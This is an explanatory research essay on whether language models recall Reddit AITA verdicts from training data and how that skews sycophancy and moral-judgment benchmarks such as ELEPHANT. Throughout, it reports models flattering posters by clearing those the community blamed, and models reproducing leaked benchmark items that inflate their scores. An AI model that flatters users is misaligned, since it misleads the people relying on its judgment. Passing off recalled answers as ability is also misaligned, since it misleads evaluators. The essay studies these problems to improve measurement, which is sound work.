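Counting copies that already exist on the web doesn't establish that repetition causes memorization, because heavily repeated passages are often licences or templates, which may be easy to memorize for other reasons. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their own copies to the training data. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens, made altered versions of each, and continued training four small models with these texts included. They then measured how strongly the models had memorized the passages by checking how well a statistical test could distinguish them from similar ones the models had never seen.

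The researchers expressed the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. A value of 1 means the altered copy strengthens the model's memory of the original as much as an exact copy does, and 0 means it has no effect.

| Change to the 100-token passage | Value compared with an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted after every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
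| 10% of tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50% of tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

These results suggest that lightly edited reposts can greatly strengthen a model's memory of the original. Two copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced strengthened it more than one exact copy did. A news page that breaks up a long quotation with the journalist's remarks resembles the passages with inserted tokens, although the experiment used random tokens and much shorter interruptions.

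Paraphrases added much less, and most of their effect seems to come from leftover wording. The value was highest (0.34) for GPT-4o's paraphrases, which kept the most of the original, and lowest (0.13) for Llama 3 8B's, which kept the least. Replacing 15% of a passage's tokens with random ones damages its meaning, but still gave a value of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases. Ntumba (2026) writes in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies. That is fair for light edits but not for paraphrases.

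Altered copies are also common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, even after document-level deduplication. Each sequence also had an average of about 4,000 close variants, or more than 20,000 when heavier edits were counted. Removing repeated 50-token strings would still have left thousands of these variants. The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated sequences, so these numbers don't describe a typical web page or Reddit post.

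The four models in the experiment had fewer than 3 billion parameters each, and the researchers added their passages after the models' original training. Shilov and colleagues note that meaning may matter more in bigger models trained from scratch. There is some evidence for this, since larger models respond in increasingly similar ways during training to texts that have the same meaning but different wording. A paraphrase may therefore act more like a repeat for a current model than it did in this experiment.

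### Popular books as a comparison

Researchers have studied memorization of books more closely than memorization of Reddit posts. They often use a book's popularity as a proxy for how many copies of its text are in the training data.

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 571 works of fiction. They took 100 short passages from each book, hid a character's name in each passage and asked the model to fill it in. The passages contained no other names, so the answer was nearly impossible to work out from context. One researcher who tried the task got 0%, and always guessing "Mary" would have scored 0.6%. GPT-4 got 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% on the first Harry Potter book.

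The researchers also searched the web for ten-word strings from each book. For books published before 1928, GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of Google results (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). For later books, most of them in copyright, the correlation was 0.37. Chang and colleagues point out that popularity could explain both correlations. A famous novel has more full copies online, but also more reviews, study guides and quotation pages.

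Their next experiment is the closest comparison to an AITA test. They gave the models 250-word passages and asked when each book was first published. GPT-4 was wrong by an average of 0.6 years on the tenth of books it had memorized best, and by 14.5 years on the tenth it had memorized least. A model could estimate the date from the style of a passage, but it could also recognize the book and recall the year. The researchers then asked how much time passes within each passage, which depends on the passage and is not a well-known fact about the book. GPT-4 again seemed to do better on the books it had memorized best, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers compared the top and bottom fifths instead of tenths.

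An AITA verdict is a short fact about a whole text, more like a publication year than the length of a scene. A model that recognises the text can recall the verdict without working through the details. The comparison is imperfect because web pages may give different verdicts for the same post, whereas a publication year has one right answer.

*Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether versions of Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce text from books. It gave the model 500 tokens from a book and compared the next 30 tokens it produced with the original. Of nine books tested with the base model, five had a median similarity above 0.4 and four were below 0.2. Two of those four had appeared on Project Gutenberg, the free e-book library, only after the model's knowledge cutoff. The other two had at most two ratings on Goodreads, the book review site. In a version of the model with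 extra training, similarity across 32 books had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of Goodreads ratings.

Popularity was not a perfect guide, since *The First Book of Adam and Eve* was among the five high-scoring books with only 344 ratings. Ratings reflect the number of readers rather than copies, and an old religious text may have many copies online but few Goodreads reviews. Similarly, an AITA post's score is an imperfect measure of how often the post was republished.

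Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that a model, given 50 tokens, would produce exactly the next 50. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from a large collection of books, but nearly all of *1984*. Passages with at least a 1% chance of exact reproduction covered 91% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel. A model can therefore have memorized a few famous items in a test set almost completely even when its average for the whole set is low.

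The same study tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could reproduce only widely quoted passages, such as lines from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which it had presumably learned from other sources. A model could similarly learn a viral post from articles and reposts even if its developer had excluded Reddit from its training data.

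Commercial models memorize text too. The Atlantic's *AI’s Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale found large portions of text stored in versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

### Why removing one copy changes little

One study appears to contradict all this, because it found less memorization for text with more near-duplicates. The reason is that it defined memorization differently. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, asked how much a model's performance on a document depends on having trained on that particular document:

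counterfactual memorization of a document = average accuracy of models trained with it − average accuracy of models trained without it

Accuracy here is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. To estimate counterfactual memorization, the researchers trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. In the news dataset, about 38,000 of roughly 2 million documents had at least one near-duplicate. Among those documents, the ones with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization (a correlation of −0.39).

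A model trained without one copy of a story had a 75% chance of also missing any other given copy. If the story had five other copies, about 24% of the models trained without the first had not seen the story at all. The plane-seat story had at least 18 retellings. If they were all close copies, removing one would leave 17, and fewer than 1% of the models that missed the removed copy would also have missed all the others. Models trained with and without that page would then perform almost equally well, because nearly all of them would have seen the story.

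A low value can therefore mean that the models learned nothing specific from a document, or that they learned the same thing from other copies. A model may remember the story in a viral post even when the post's value is low. For the same reason, a developer who removed only the original Reddit thread might hardly change what the model remembers.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how training on one document affects predictions about another. In one example, two websites published slightly different reports of the same ice hockey match, and training on one report raised accuracy on the other by 6.7 percentage points. The reports shared long stretches of wording, and the researchers found that such overlap usually explained these effects. They suspected that more capable models would also transfer information between texts that have the same meaning but share little wording.

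### How a model can learn the verdict without the wording

The experiments with paraphrases measured memory for exact text. To recall a verdict, a model only has to recognise the story and connect it with the judgment, and varied wording may help with both.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* by training small models on short biographies of 100,000 fictional people, with details such as birthplace, university and employer. They also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography, the models could reproduce the text but answered only about 10% of the questions correctly. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to more than 95%.

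The likely explanation is that repeated identical text lets a model learn a detail as the next words in a fixed passage. Varied text makes that shortcut less useful because the words before the detail keep changing, so the model does better by connecting the detail directly with the person. For the bicycle post, 20 identical reposts might teach a model to recite the text, while 20 different articles might teach it that the man who repainted his flatmate's heirloom was in the wrong.

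This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but weaker evidence of how often it affects AITA posts. The models were trained on each biography hundreds of times, and every fictional person had a unique name. AITA posters are usually anonymous, so a model has to identify a story by its events. A story about a man who charged his seatmate $150 is distinctive enough for this to work, but a dispute about whose turn it was to wash up probably isn't.

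Models can also misidentify text. Chang and colleagues found that when ChatGPT and GPT-4 guessed the wrong character name, the guess was more likely to come from a book the models had memorized than from one they hadn't. A model might similarly mistake a new conflict for a famous one and repeat the famous one's verdict, although nobody has shown this in these experiments.

The verdict also has to appear with the story. Articles that leave out the reaction, or report only that readers disagreed, give the model no clear answer to recall.

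The order of the information may also matter. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on many differently worded statements of invented facts, such as a composer's name followed by the title of a piece. The models answered well when a question followed the same order as the training text, but almost always failed when the order was reversed, for example when they were given the title and asked for the composer.

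An AITA test gives a model the story and then asks for the verdict. A thread or compilation usually follows the same order, with the judgment after the post. A headline such as "Redditors blame man for repainting flatmate's heirloom" puts the judgment first, so on its own it may do less to help a model recall the verdict from the story. Many articles also quote readers' reactions after the story, which matches the order of the test.

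### Benchmark answers in current models

Recent models give direct evidence that a question and its answer can stay together in memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Sometimes the model then produced other questions from the same test.

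The researchers counted an item as leaked only if it was absent from the prompt and the model reproduced the complete question, any answer options or context, and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval (a programming test), 85% of OpenBookQA (a science test) and 80% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Its copy of one programming problem included the original misspelling "examble", which is very hard to explain unless the test, or a copy of it, was in the training data.

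Other models leaked far less. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell by 16.6 points, moving it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjusted figure probably understates what ERNIE can do, since it might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway, but the drop shows how much of the original score could have come from memory.

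None of the 20 benchmarks uses AITA posts. Benchmark files also make memorization easy, because they put each question next to its answer in a regular format and many websites host the same file. News articles about a post are usually much less regular. The closest AITA equivalent is a research dataset that stores each post with its verdict. If a developer trained a model on such a dataset, the model could learn the pairs directly, even for posts that no journalist covered.

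### How far the results apply to 400-word posts

A 400-word post is about 530 tokens, which is long enough for the tests of exact recall and longer than the passages from which GPT-4 recalled publication years. So length is not a good reason to dismiss the comparison with books. A short text may even be easier to cover completely, since one article can quote most of a post but only a tiny part of a novel.

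The number of copies is a bigger difference. Chang and colleagues found an average of 3,074 Google results for ten-word strings from the first Harry Potter book. The plane-seat post had 18 known retellings, most of them partial. If deduplication left ten of them, and each counted as 0.13 to 0.65 of an exact copy, as in the experiments with paraphrases and light edits, together they would equal only about one to seven exact copies. This estimate is rough because the experiments did not use partial quotations and a web search misses many copies. Still, GPT-Neo rarely reproduced passages with so few copies, so a small model probably couldn't reproduce that post word for word.

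A larger model may need fewer copies than GPT-Neo did. Strings from *A Game of Thrones* averaged only 41 Google results each, yet the novel was among the 20 copyrighted books GPT-4 had memorized best. But Carlini and colleagues found that the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on a deduplicated and somewhat different dataset, had memorized a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Careful data preparation may explain this, but the researchers couldn't rule out the difference in training data as the cause.

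Rewrites help a model remember a post's verdict more than its wording. Ten articles that tell the story in different words add little to a model's ability to recite it, but each is another example that connects the events with a judgment. If a post is distinctive and its coverage is consistent about who was at fault, a model may well remember the verdict but not the poster's sentences. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments counted the copies of an AITA post and then tested a model's memory of its verdict.

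## How evaluation sets come to favour popular posts

Researchers who build AITA test sets usually want posts with reliable verdicts and little spam. Keeping only posts that attracted votes or comments is an easy way to get both, but it also raises the share of viral posts. A minimum score of 3 raises that share only slightly, while a list of a year's highest-scoring posts could consist almost entirely of viral ones.

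### Why researchers filter by votes and comments

A verdict from a few readers can easily be due to chance. Suppose 60% of AITA's readers would clear a poster. If 11 random readers vote, there is a 25% chance that the majority will blame the poster. With 101 voters, the chance falls to about 2%. AITA's bot uses the highest-scored comment rather than the majority, but that method is also less reliable when few people take part.

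*Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) excluded posts with fewer than 50 comments for this reason, which left 7,500 posts with about 1.26 million tagged comments, an average of 168 per post. Once a thread reaches a certain size, extra comments probably add little, since most voters can already see the eventual top comment.

Filters also remove spam and careless posts. Nguyen and colleagues required at least 1 vote, 10 comments and 50 words, which reduced their collection from 148,691 posts to 108,307. They noted that posts with fewer than 10 comments made up a fifth of the data and were generally of lower quality. O'Brien (2020), in *AITA for making this?*, kept only posts with a score of at least 3, citing OpenAI's similar rule for Reddit links as the precedent.

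### Reddit's ranked lists

Reddit can rank a forum's posts by score over a week, a month, a year or all time. Goglia and Vega used these "top" lists to collect their 6,366 threads in September and October 2023. They limited each of their ten queries to 1,000 posts to comply with Reddit's API rules. They were studying how threads grow, not how language models judge, but their dataset shows what a researcher gets from these lists.

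A top list's selectivity depends on the period it covers. The bot's figures in *amitheasshole flairs* work out at about 2,100 verdicts a week, so a weekly list of 1,000 would include almost half of the judged posts. At the same rate, the forum would judge about 108,000 posts a year, and a yearly list would include fewer than 1% of them. The number of comments per thread in Goglia and Vega's data reflects this difference:

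| Top list | Threads, without duplicates | Average comments per thread |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate weeks | 4,067 | 170 |
| October 2023 | 526 | 665 |
| 2023 | 1,022 | 3,187 |
| All time | 751 | 2,761 |

The average judged post in the bot's figures had 140 comments, not far below the average for the weekly lists. Almost two-thirds of the "top" threads came from those lists, so many were probably fairly ordinary posts.

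Top lists are convenient partly because the official API has no easy way to request posts from a particular period. Sabri and Bsher (2023), in *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning*, give this as a reason for using Pushshift, which let them specify a start and end date. They obtained 1.6 million post IDs from Pushshift, then downloaded the posts through the official API with 100 bots, which reduced the time needed from 33 days to eight hours.

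Reddit's 2023 restrictions on Pushshift made this method harder to repeat, but recent studies have still found ways to get posts without relying on top lists. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, both selected AITA posts by date. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports collecting recent posts from another forum through Pushshift's API in March 2026.

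However, a date range doesn't guarantee a representative sample. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's final set has 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025. At the bot's 2022–23 rate, the forum would have judged about 27,000 posts in that time. The forum may have become less active, and the researchers removed deleted posts and those under 1,000 characters, but this may not explain the whole difference. If the API returned popular posts first, the sample could still favour them.

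### Selection rules compared

O'Brien's dataset is one of the most reused. It began with about 355,000 posts, from the forum's early days to 1 January 2020. Keeping only posts with a score of at least 3 left about 111,000, or 31%. O'Brien then removed the many posts whose text was missing, along with posts that had one-off verdicts such as "the pizza is the asshole", which left about 63,000.

The cleaning was also meant to remove edits in which posters revealed the outcome, for example by admitting that readers were right to blame them. A model given such a post could read the verdict there without having to remember it. The public file stores each post's title, text, verdict, score and number of comments, but not the comments themselves.

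Sabri and Bsher's dataset covers posts up to April 2023. After skipping posts that had no verdict and fewer than two comments, they had 817,661 posts, about half of the IDs they started with. Further cleaning reduced this to 270,709. They required the verdict to match the top two comments, which favours clear cases, and also applied "a certain score threshold". Neither their description of the method nor their *Dataset Card for AITA Reddit Posts and Comments* gives the number, but the dataset includes every post's score, so anyone who downloads it can find the lowest score.

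Other researchers select for agreement instead of popularity. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* kept posts on which at least 70% of the judgments agreed on YTA or NTA. Each post also had to involve exactly one other person and state both people's genders. The stated rules, which include no minimum score, left 11,270 posts.

The fraction of posts a filter keeps limits how much it can favour viral ones. A filter that keeps a quarter of all posts can increase the share of viral posts at most fourfold, and only if it keeps every viral post. The table gives this limit for the datasets whose starting and final numbers are available, and for two kinds of top list.

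| Source of posts | Main rule | Share kept | Largest possible increase in viral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | At least 1 vote, 10 comments and 50 words | 73% | 1.4 times |
| Weekly top list | 1,000 highest scores | About 48% | 2.1 times |
| O'Brien | Score of at least 3, then cleaning | 18% | 5.6 times |
| Sabri and Bsher | Unspecified minimum score, verdict matches top two comments | 17% | 5.9 times |
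| Yearly top list | 1,000 highest scores | About 0.9% | 108 times |

The true increases for O'Brien's dataset and Sabri and Bsher's are probably well below the limits, because both datasets exclude many posts for reasons unrelated to popularity, such as missing text, and some of those posts would have been viral.

The recent model evaluations described above selected posts by date or agreement, or reused an older dataset. None took its posts from a yearly or all-time top list. The third claim in the chain, that some test sets favour popular posts, is therefore only weakly true of low-threshold datasets.

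### Where ELEPHANT's posts come from

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of the sycophancy benchmark ELEPHANT. It had 2,000 YTA posts and 2,000 NTA posts from two existing collections, O'Brien's dataset and one that Vijjini and colleagues (2024) used. The researchers downloaded each post's top comment and treated its verdict as the correct answer.

The final version, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *ELEPHANT*, has four subsets. Two of them depend on AITA verdicts:

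- AITA-YTA contains 2,000 posts whose authors the community blamed, each with the highest-voted human comment. Another model, GPT-4o, checks whether the tested model's reply reassures the poster, avoids clear guidance or accepts the poster's view of the situation. The researchers compare the results with those for the human comments.
- AITA-NTA-FLIP contains 1,591 pairs. The researchers sampled 2,000 NTA posts, used GPT-4o to find those in which the other person was clearly at fault, and had it rewrite each story from that person's side. The rewritten version is called a flipped post. A model counts as morally sycophantic on a pair if it returns NTA for both versions.

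The other two subsets contain 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 3,777 statements from r/Advice that make questionable assumptions.

Cheng and colleagues do not state a minimum score of their own or break down the AITA posts by source, so it is unclear how many passed O'Brien's threshold. For AITA-NTA-FLIP, the requirement that the other person be clearly at fault may have shaped the sample more than the posts' scores did.

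The age and format of O'Brien's dataset may matter more than its threshold. O'Brien planned monthly updates, but the original release only covers posts up to January 2020, years before the knowledge cutoffs of current models. The file is also public and lists each story next to its verdict, so a model trained on it could learn the verdicts on obscure posts too, and removing viral posts from ELEPHANT would not prevent this.

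*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details in the rewriting. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 percentage points. The remaining rate was still substantial, but the drop shows that the wording of a test item can affect the result even if the model has not memorised the original post.

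### Reuse in later studies

Several later studies reuse the same collections of posts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses 2,000 YTA posts from earlier AITA datasets. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* uses 200 AITA posts from data that it credits to O'Brien, Vijjini and Cheng.

Three more papers from 2026 use ELEPHANT directly:

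- Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran all four subsets on three families of open models at different stages of training. The models' combined ELEPHANT scores were 41% to 53% after pretraining and 74% to 87% at the end. Most of the increase had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations.
- Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on a random 1,000 of the YTA posts and 1,000 of the flipped pairs. They compared the public chat interfaces with the APIs that developers use. DeepSeek sided with both parties in 43% of pairs through its chat interface and 82.3% through its API.
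- Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used the YTA posts and flipped pairs to compare four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Three had instructions that made them more or less agreeable, and the fourth had no special instructions.

These studies answer different questions, but they are not independent checks on contamination. If a model has memorised the verdict on an ELEPHANT post, that can affect the results of every study that includes the post. The risk grows with time, because each reuse can create new public copies of the posts, and newer models may train on those copies.

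### A low threshold compared with a top list

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule could matter. Suppose that 1% of AITA posts are viral, and that a model recalls the verdict on 40% of viral posts and 2% of the rest. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements. The expected share of verdicts that the model recalls in a sample is:

expected recall = (viral share × 0.40) + (ordinary share × 0.02)

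In a random sample, this is (0.01 × 0.40) + (0.99 × 0.02), or 2.4%.

Now suppose a researcher keeps the top 31% of posts by score, the share that passed O'Brien's threshold. If every viral post passes, viral posts make up 0.01/0.31, or 3.2%, of the posts kept. Expected recall is then (0.032 × 0.40) + (0.968 × 0.02), which is also about 3.2%. The threshold more than triples the share of viral posts but raises expected recall by less than one percentage point.

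A sample made up only of viral posts has an expected recall of 40%. A list of the year's top posts would have nearly the same expected recall if the viral posts were also the highest-scoring 1%.

Among 2,000 posts above the threshold, the model would recall about 65 verdicts, about 26 from viral posts and 39 from ordinary ones. Ordinary posts account for more because there are many more of them. Removing every viral post would therefore leave most of the recalled verdicts in the test.

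The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Random sample | Top 31% by score | Viral posts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3.2% | 40% |
| Model recalls 10% of viral posts | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% |
| Model recalls 80% of viral posts | 2.8% | 4.5% | 80% |
| 0.1% of posts are viral | 2.0% | 2.1% | 40% |
| 5% of posts are viral | 3.9% | 8.1% | 40% |
| Model recalls 10% of ordinary posts | 10.3% | 11.0% | 40% |

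The low threshold roughly doubles expected recall if 5% of posts are viral, but it makes almost no difference if viral posts are much rarer, however well the model has memorised them.

A model trained on O'Brien's file might recall the verdicts on many obscure posts, which would raise its scores on every kind of sample. If it remembered ordinary and viral posts equally well, the selection rule would no longer matter.

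The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of O'Brien's threshold. Sabri and Bsher's figures suggest that about half of all submissions lack a usable verdict, so a random sample of judged posts would exclude them. Most of them probably have very low scores. If they are all ordinary posts, 2% of the remaining posts are viral, and expected recall in a random sample is 2.8% instead of 2.4%. The threshold then adds only about half a percentage point.

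Mixed samples fall in between. About 28% of Goglia and Vega's threads came from the yearly and all-time lists. If all of these threads were viral, as well as 2% of the threads from the weekly lists and 9% from the monthly list, expected recall for the whole dataset would be about 13%.

### What else popularity selects for

High-scoring posts differ from others in ways that can change a model's results even if it has no memory of them. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* found, for example, that NTA posts typically score higher than posts whose authors the community blamed. This fits the NTA share of 80% among Goglia and Vega's top threads, against 72% in the bot's figures. A program that always answered NTA would therefore agree with the community about eight percentage points more often on the popular posts, and an evaluator could mistake that increase for memory of the posts.

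Selecting popular posts by a minimum number of comments rather than a minimum score may have the opposite effect, favouring posters whom readers blamed over those they cleared. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, YTA posts had an average of 107.6 comments and NTA posts 79.4.

Popular posts may also have clearer verdicts. Goglia and Vega measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when every vote has the same tag and rises as the votes spread across more tags:

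H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of votes for each tag. A thread split five to one between two tags has an entropy of 0.65. About 53% of the top threads were below that value, so their readers mostly agreed. Russo and colleagues selected posts by date, and levels of agreement on those posts were spread almost evenly between an even split and unanimity, so only about a third would be above five to one. The comparison is rough, because the two studies covered different years and Russo and colleagues counted only YTA and NTA comments.

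Models match human judgments more closely on stories that people agree about. Russo and colleagues asked models to judge each story many times and compared the share of "acceptable" answers with the share among human commenters. For GPT models, the average gap was 25 percentage points overall but about 34 points on the most divided stories. A model could therefore do better on popular posts simply because people agree more about them.

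Every post in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* had at least 70% agreement. Even so, the posts whose verdicts changed with the characters' genders had slightly lower agreement (84% to 87%) than those whose verdicts stayed the same (about 88%).

There is less evidence about topic. AITA's moderators say that the most dramatic stories tend to reach the front page, which suggests that high-scoring posts include more unusual conflicts and fewer everyday disputes over things like washing up. Nguyen and colleagues sorted posts into 47 topics and found that family stories mostly received NTA verdicts. If family stories also score higher than average, a sample of popular posts would contain more of them, and therefore more NTA verdicts. This would be easy to check with O'Brien's dataset, which includes the text and score of every post.

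## What remembered verdicts do to test results

An agreement rate mixes two kinds of answer: verdicts that the model recalled and verdicts that it reached by judging the story. The measured rate is a weighted average of the two:

A = m·r + (1 − m)·a

- A is the agreement rate that the researcher measures.
- m is the share of posts whose verdicts the model recalls.
- r is the agreement rate on those posts. It can be below 1, because a copy may have reported a different verdict or the model may recall a verdict and still answer otherwise.
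- a is the agreement rate on the remaining posts.

Suppose that r is 0.95 and a is 0.65. In the previous section's invented example, the model recalled 40% of the verdicts in a sample of viral posts, which gives A = (0.40 × 0.95) + (0.60 × 0.65) = 0.77. In a random sample, it recalled 2.4%, so A is 0.66. The model scores 11 points higher on the viral posts, even though its ability to judge a new story is the same in both cases.

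The model would have judged many of the recalled posts correctly without memory, so memory explains only part of its score on them. If the recalled posts are as hard as the others, memory adds m(r − a) to the overall score, which is 12 points for the viral sample and 0.7 points for the random one. But popular posts may have clearer verdicts. If the model could have matched 80% of the recalled verdicts without remembering them, memory would add only 6 points to the viral score.

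Recall can also reverse the ranking of two models. A model with better judgment (a = 0.70) that recalls 5% of the verdicts scores 0.71, while the model with weaker judgment that recalls 40% scores 0.77.

### Distortions by type of test

Remembered verdicts raise a model's agreement rate most where its own judgment is worst. Without memory, a lenient model might match 88% of NTA verdicts and 60% of YTA verdicts. If it recalls 40% of the verdicts in each group, those rates rise to 93% and 76%. The gap shrinks from 28 points to 17, so the model looks less lenient than it is.

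The same effect makes a sycophantic model look less sycophantic than it is. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* uses the top comment as the correct answer for its 2,000 YTA posts. If a model would clear 40% of these posters on its own judgment, but recalls the verdicts on 40% of the posts and clears only 5% of those posters, it would clear (0.40 × 0.05) + (0.60 × 0.40), or 26%, overall. It would still clear 40% of posters whose stories it had never seen.

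A remembered verdict affects free-text replies less directly than one-word answers, because a model could remember that readers blamed the poster and still write a soothing reply. When Yang and colleagues ran ELEPHANT, they scored free-text replies to YTA posts and asked for a one-word verdict in a separate prompt.

The direction of the error on flipped posts depends on what the model remembers. ELEPHANT's flipped pairs all start from an NTA post, and a model that clears both tellers is counted as sycophantic. The table covers 100 invented pairs. Without memory, the model clears 88% of the original posters and 50% of the other parties, and the two answers are independent.

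| What the model remembers | NTA on original | NTA on flipped post | Pairs counted as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88 | 50 | 44 |
| The original's verdict, but it doesn't recognise the flipped post | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Who was at fault, in both versions | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only that the story goes with "NTA" | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model gets a perfect result without judging anything if it remembers who behaved badly. If it has only linked the story with "NTA", it gets the worst possible result, even if it has no tendency to flatter. Real models presumably recall only some of the stories and could make different mistakes on different pairs, so the errors might partly cancel out.

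*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also counts pairs in which a model blames both tellers. That count identifies a model that is merely harsh, but it can't show whether a model is recalling verdicts. In the example, the count would be 6 pairs in the row without memory and 0 in the other three rows.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models carry an old answer over to a changed question. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text into which they had inserted test questions and answers a controlled number of times. One test, WinoGrande, has pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. The models did worse on the twin of a sentence they had seen than on completely unseen sentences. This result resembles the last row of the table. However, a flipped AITA post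 is harder to recognise than a WinoGrande twin, because it retells the whole story instead of changing only a word or so.

Recall can also hide bias. In a test that changes the genders of the people in a post, a model that recalls the verdict may give that verdict for every version. The evaluator would then see consistent answers, even though the model might treat men and women differently in a new story.

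### A test on top-rated posts

The evaluation most exposed to this problem is *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025). It uses 847 top-rated AITA posts from 2018 to 2025, collected in August 2025 and averaging about 430 words. Li, Kang and De Bie took each post's verdict from its flair, merged NAH with NTA, and dropped ambiguous or contested cases. The final set has 454 YTA posts and 393 NTA posts. YTA verdicts make up a much smaller share of posts on the forum, so they probably chose posts partly by verdict.

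Five models read each post. The prompt told them to act as an impartial evaluator and say, yes or no, whether the person had "acted like an asshole", with a short explanation.

| Model | Agreement on YTA posts | Agreement on NTA posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 50.9% | 89.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.8% | 74.8% |
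| Majority of the five | 60.8% | 87.5% |

The models were more lenient than the forum. Leaving out ties, a majority of models cleared the poster in 155 of 431 YTA posts (36.0%) but blamed the poster in only 38 of 382 NTA posts (9.9%). The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Those 155 posts are evidence against widespread recall. They were top-rated stories with clear verdicts, and some had been online for years, yet most of the models gave the opposite answer to each one. Those models either had not learned the verdict or did not use it.

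Gemini is the exception to the lenient pattern, but memory is a poor explanation for its results. Remembering the verdicts should raise agreement with them on both kinds of post, whereas Gemini had the highest agreement rate on YTA posts and the lowest on NTA posts. A model that is quicker to blame people would produce the same results.

Li and colleagues also had DeepSeek R1 translate the posts into Chinese and repeated the test. On YTA posts, the rate at which DeepSeek and Qwen blamed the poster fell by over 20%, while Claude's verdicts stayed stable. Memorisation could explain the drop, if the two models had associated the English wording with YTA and the translation broke that association.

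But verdicts also change when memory is an unlikely cause. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote posts from early 2025, chosen to reduce overlap with training data, and compared four models' verdicts before and after. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, since the models changed their verdicts on 4% to 13% of posts when asked again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. A translation changes every word, so it could shift many verdicts even if the model had not memorized the posts.

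The translation may also be responsible, as DeepSeek R1 was both translator and test subject, a problem Li and colleagues acknowledge. If its Chinese versions had made the posters sound much more sympathetic, Claude's verdicts would probably have changed too. The models may also judge conflicts differently in Chinese. A translation test would be better evidence of recall if it also included new posts, because the models could have memorized verdicts only for the old ones.

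### How much recall the results allow

The formula can be rearranged to estimate the share of recalled verdicts:

m = (A − a)/(r − a)

It works best here on the average of a model's YTA and NTA agreement rates, because leniency raises NTA agreement and lowers YTA agreement. A program that guessed at random, or always answered NTA, would average 50%. The table assumes that r is 0.95 and that each model recalled the same share of YTA verdicts as of NTA verdicts. A dash means the assumed value of a is higher than the model's actual result.

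| Model | Average agreement | m if a = 0.50 | m if a = 0.60 | m if a = 0.65 | m if a = 0.70 | m if a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 70.1% | 45% | 29% | 17% | Under 1% | – |
| Qwen 3 | 70.3% | 45% | 29% | 18% | 1% | – |
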